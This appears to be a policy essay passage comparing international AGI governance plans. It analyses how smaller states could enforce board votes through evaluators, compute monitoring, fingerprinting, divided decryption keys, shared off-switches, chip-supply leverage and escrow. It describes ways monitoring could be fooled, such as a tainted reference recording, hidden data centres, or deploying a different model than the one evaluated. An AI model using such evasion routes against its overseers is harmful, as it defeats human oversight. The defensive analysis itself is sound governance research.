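| Plan | Income or access for other countries | Who decides | What China could gain | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | 48% of the equity, chips for members, and limited model access for countries in good standing | The United States on most questions, with some founders' consent on major ones | Up to 23% of the equity, with votes | Frontier training outside the project |
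| Open global investment | Profits for anyone who buys shares | Holders of high-vote shares, within the host government's rules | Perhaps 20% of the profits, probably with fewer votes | Only the price of the shares |
| Chips for Peace | Subsidised access, computing power, training or cash | Each state at home, under common standards | Chips, if members admit it | Some freedom over its own developers and chip exports |
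| Draft halt agreement | Chips for permitted uses, but no share of profits | The United States and China, each with a veto | An equal veto and an end to the race | More capable AI |

Open global investment would require the least of China and give it correspondingly little control. The halt would require much more but give China a veto. Intelsat for AGI would also require China to stop competing, but would give it only a minority stake in a project led by the United States. That makes it more suitable for American allies, which might otherwise have no share in AGI, than for China, which has a serious programme of its own.

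The plans also disagree about whether to build AGI soon. Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, while Scher and colleagues would ban even far smaller runs. A country that thinks AGI is too dangerous wouldn't be satisfied with a larger share of the equity in a project to build it.

Countries could still adopt parts of several plans in sequence. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. If the United States and China both had to approve that project's terms, China could use its veto to demand more than the 23% that Forethought leaves for all later investors. Smaller countries would have no veto, so they would need to secure shares and votes in the later project before agreeing to the halt.

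## What makes a say binding on whoever runs the systems?

A country can hold votes on an AI project's board and still have little influence over the project, because the people who run the systems know more than the board and can act without it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

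### Why an uninformed board says yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent looks for good ones. The principal learns what the projects would bring with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is higher the more their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of checking, she can expect

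EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers the cases in which only the agent is informed and she accepts his proposal, because doing nothing would give her a payoff of zero and choosing blindly could be disastrous.

Suppose the board of an AI project is the principal, and it gets 100 (B) from its own first choice and 60 (αB) from the developer's. The developer learns the projects' payoffs 90% of the time, but the board has few staff and learns them only 10% of the time. The board then gets its first choice 10% of the time, the developer gets its own 81% of the time, and nothing goes ahead in the other 9%. The board has all the formal authority, but the developer usually decides. The board's expected payoff is 58.6, compared with 77 if it learned the payoffs half of the time.

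A board that must approve the deployment of a powerful model may face worse odds than this. Suppose each member country gains 10 from a safe launch and loses 40 from an unsafe one, and the members can't tell which launches are unsafe. If they think 10% are, each launch is worth 5 on average, so they approve them all, including the unsafe ones. If they think 30% are, each launch is worth −5, so they refuse them all, including the 70% that are safe. A reliable safety test would be worth 4 per launch to each member in the first case and 7 in the second.

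An uninformed board can still use its authority to demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole note that if the agent can prove what a project would do, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful projects. A treaty could likewise require the developer to show that a model is safe, so that the board doesn't have to find the faults itself. But the board still needs someone who can judge the evidence.

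In the model, principals check less when they have too many decisions to make, when a decision is urgent, or when several of them share the benefit of checking. If a test costs 20 and is worth 4 to each of nine members, no member will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 36 to the group. The members would do better to jointly fund one team of evaluators.

The developer may also prefer to keep information from the board. In the model, an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's withholds information that would help the principal overrule him. Evaluators therefore need a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

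### What could a weaker party use?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a scale from deployable to speculative. The table's ratings for inspections, off-switches and export controls come from this paper.

| Instrument | What it lets a weaker party do | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with inside access | Judge a model before voting on it | Tried on a small public model |
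| Checks on computing use | Detect banned training | Inspections are deployable, but automatic checks are experimental |
| Data centres in several countries | Cut power to part of the project | Needs no new technology |
| Shared off-switches | Stop chips wherever they are | Switches in chips need research, and shared control is speculative |
| Encrypted weights with a divided key | Keep a stored model unusable | Works on small statistical models |
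| Control of chip supply | Slow the leader's growth | Export controls are already in force |
| Phased steps, escrow and exit rights | Limit its losses if the leader cheats | Need no new technology, but do need a trusted design |

### Evaluators and inspectors

An evaluator may have to test a model without seeing its weights, while keeping its own questions secret from the developer. The UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from both sides. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluators could choose their own inputs, and the test ran in under two hours. But the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, so the trial tested the method without showing whether it would protect valuable secrets.

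Evaluators with inside access can still be misled if the developer shows them one version and deploys another, or keeps a more capable model in-house. Inspectors would also have to check what the computers are doing. Ansari thinks ordinary inspections are ready to use, but cites a study that found that the most demanding audits, meant to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

Automatic checks could cover the time between visits. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program trained only on these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained banned training, even when the operator disguised it. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

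The weak point was the reference recording. When Kimpson added training to that recording, the program could miss hidden training without raising alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip runs while they record. The experiment also used a small model on one chip, whereas frontier training uses many thousands of chips.

Another approach is to record all data that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that computes a short digital fingerprint of this traffic. Inspectors keep only the fingerprints, but they can later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of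 finding at least one false record.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built, because optical splitters let each watch what the device sends. However, the device exists only as a specification. It would make the results of secret work hard to smuggle out, but would not directly stop the work. It also relies on someone guarding the building against hidden transmitters and having found all the other data centres.

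Finding those data centres may be the hardest part. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that outsiders can mostly find facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (a measure based on a common AI chip), because they use about 10 megawatts or more and need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings. An owner who is actively hiding a facility might be able to conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

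How easily a hidden site could break a treaty depends on how many operations the treaty allows. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would take three days to reach the draft halt agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but about eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ in the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI.

### Who can switch the system off?

Under Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, half of the computing power would be outside the United States. A government hosting a data centre can send in police or cut the power without asking Washington. But if the other hosts shut down their half, a training run with 100 days left might take 200 days on the American half. Running a finished model might take far fewer chips than training it, so the United States could still use one. More sites would also give thieves more places to attack.

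Shared off-switches could cover chips in the leader's own data centres. In one design, each chip contains many small locks and stops working unless it receives a new digital licence at regular intervals. This is safer than relying on a shutdown signal, which the leader could block. Several governments could share the power to renew the licence, but Ansari found no prototype of this. Designers haven't settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government didn't respond.

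Requiring more governments to act together to stop the system makes a wrongful shutdown less likely. Suppose each of nine members has a 2% chance a year of trying to stop the system by mistake or to extort money. If any one of them can stop it alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 17% a year. If three must act together, and their wrongful attempts are independent, it is about 0.06%. But a single member that correctly sees a danger then has to persuade two others.

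Koopmanschap and Barten consider cutting the power to a monitored building a reliable last resort. It needs no special chips, but whoever cuts the power has to be able to reach the building. They don't work out who would run the controls, what would trigger a shutdown, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Dividing the key to a model

Forethought also suggests encrypting the model weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

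Suppose a designer wants to divide the key 7 among three members so that any two can recover it. The designer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives the members the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. One point alone is compatible with every possible key. If six of nine members must agree, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

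The cryptography is well understood. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses such a scheme to let several parties adapt a model together without revealing their data, though its implementation requires every party to take part in decryption. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites fitted a small statistical model this way, and the results matched an ordinary calculation to within two trillionths.

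Running a large model while nobody can see its weights is much harder. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the best system of this kind takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Secure hardware adds less than 7% to the running time, but its users have to trust the manufacturer and hope nobody finds a way to extract the secrets.

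A divided key therefore protects a stored model better than a model in use. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt the weights for a test, the country that runs the test could keep a copy and ignore the next vote. If each founder holds one part, six founders could also decrypt the model without the United States and run it on the computers they host, so the United States would probably insist on a second lock that only it can open.

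### Is a threat better than a vote?

Some countries can pressure the leader without a treaty right. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining the AI institutions it proposes. A supplier might also use this position to get a seat. Scher and colleagues would consider adding countries with specific leverage over AI development to the council that the United States and China control.

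Withholding chips doesn't stop the leader from using the ones it already has. Suppose the leader has 10 million chips and buys 5 million a year. A ban on sales would still leave it with 10 million, which may be plenty for a launch next month. The ban matters more if the next model needs 20 million. A ban also costs the supplier sales and may provoke retaliation.

Suppose the leader gains 20 from launching a model and the supplier loses 12. The supplier threatens to withhold chips, which would lose the supplier 8 and the leader 30. If the leader can still withdraw the model, carrying out the threat makes sense, because the supplier gives up 8 to avoid losing 12 and the leader would rather give up its gain of 20 than lose 30. If the launch can't be reversed, for example because the leader has published the weights, the supplier would lose another 8 and recover nothing. The leader may then doubt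 that the supplier will carry out its threat.

A vote is easier to use than a supply cutoff, applies to a single decision and can be held before any damage is done. It also lets a country without chip factories take part. But a vote has no effect if the leader ignores the result, whereas a supplier can stop deliveries from its own territory.

The two work better together. Supplier countries could write into their export laws that deliveries continue only while the leader respects the board's decisions. The leader would then know in advance that defying a decision would stop deliveries. The supplier would have a reason to stop them even after a launch, because backing down would weaken every later vote. Countries without suppliers would benefit too, as long as the supplier countries didn't exempt themselves.

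### Small steps, deposits and a way out

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests carrying out an agreement in small, reversible steps. Suppose a follower agrees to close ten data centres and the leader agrees to pay 10 for each. The follower could lose 100 if it closes them all before the leader pays, but only 10 if it closes one at a time and waits for each payment.

This protection is weakest near the end, when the follower has little left to withhold. The leader could pay for the last few closures in advance, but then it would bear the risk. Small steps also fail if one closure causes the kind of sudden shift in power discussed earlier.

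The leader could also put money or other assets in escrow with a third party, who would hand them to the follower if the leader broke the agreement. Suppose the leader would gain 20 by breaking it, and the third party has a 50% chance of discovering the breach and paying out. The deposit then has to be more than 40 to deter a breach. It also has to be held somewhere the leader can't seize it, and the parties have to agree on who decides what counts as a breach. If a more powerful model raised the gain from cheating to 1,000, a deposit just over 40 would no longer be enough.

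A follower can protect itself further by stopping its AI programme without dismantling it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China halting some of its frontier work but keeping the ability to restart if the United States breaks its promises. China could then threaten to restart, which it could do without anyone's permission.

The threat gets weaker as engineers leave and chips become outdated. If a programme worth 20 loses a quarter of its value each year, it is worth about 8.4 after three years. The follower could slow this decline by keeping its staff and chips busy with permitted work. But when both sides can restart quickly, each has more reason to worry that the other is about to do so. Restarting may also take too long. If the follower needs a year to restart and the leader needs six months to build a decisive system, leaving the agreement won't protect the follower.

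### A launch that three members oppose

Suppose the nine founders of Forethought's project vote on launching a new model. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany oppose it. Under the project's voting rules, the other six are just enough founders to approve the launch, but they also need another 5.3% of the votes from outside investors.

The three opponents think there is a 30% chance that the model is unsafe. With the earlier payoffs, each expects to lose 5, while the other small founders put the risk at 10% and each expect to gain 5. Now suppose the three have evaluators inside the project, who find that a user can remove the model's safeguards. Because of this evidence, South Korea raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 40%. It now expects to lose 10, so it opposes the launch, which fails because only five founders still support it.

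The United States may still want to launch. If it would gain 30 from a safe model and lose 40 from an unsafe one, it expects to gain 2 even with a 40% chance that the model is unsafe. It also runs half of the data centres. Whether it can ignore the vote depends on what the opponents can physically stop.

| What the opponents can use | Three founders object | Four founders object |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | The launch passes with enough outside votes | The launch fails, unless the United States ignores the vote |
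| Votes and a key that needs six of nine parts | The other six can decrypt the model | Nobody can decrypt the stored model |
| Votes and an off-switch that any three can use | They can stop the launch | They can stop the launch |

The divided key enforces the voting rule without giving three objectors any extra power, but it works only if the United States hasn't kept a decrypted copy. The off-switch also enforces the vote, but it would let three founders stop a launch that the rules allow. The United States might reject a project that gave three founders this power permanently.

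One compromise would let any three founders pause a launch for thirty days while evaluators investigate. After that, it would take four founders to stop the launch. The pause would have given the original three time to persuade South Korea, without letting them block the model forever. A pause would be less useful in an emergency that unfolds in hours, or if the project kept proposing more launches than the evaluators could study.

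Without a key or a switch, the three could still shut down data centres on their own territory. If the eight smaller founders hosted equal parts of the foreign half, the three would control just under 19% of the project's computing power, and the launch could continue on the rest. The Netherlands could also withhold chip-printing machines, but that would affect later models more than this one.

### When the leader no longer needs the others

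All of these instruments weaken if the leader's AI systems can replace what the others withhold. The systems might help the leader build its own chip factories, earn more than it has in escrow, or find ways around digital locks. *Sharing the AI Windfall* doesn't claim to have a solution.

In the chip supplier example, the leader backed down because it would lose 30 without deliveries and the launch was worth only 20. If its own factories later cut that loss to 5, it would go ahead with the launch. The supplier would then have no influence, even if its vote were the same size as before. A leader that still depends on the supplier may also ignore the vote if it expects its own factories to be ready before the supplier's ban does much harm.

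Scher and colleagues want governments to have an agreement ready before political leaders are willing to sign it, partly because delay gives supply chains time to spread. Like the coalition that Forethought recommends, having an agreement ready would help settle terms while the leader in AI still has something to lose.

Those terms could cover the leader's efforts to become independent. For example, members could agree that building a separate supply of advanced chips, or moving computing power out of shared sites, requires the same consent as a major launch. The other members could then object while they still had something to withhold. The leader would be giving up a route to independence, so it would want a lot in return, such as guaranteed deliveries.

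Controls built into chips may not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that they would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, export controls, and governments that can cut the power to data centres on their own soil.
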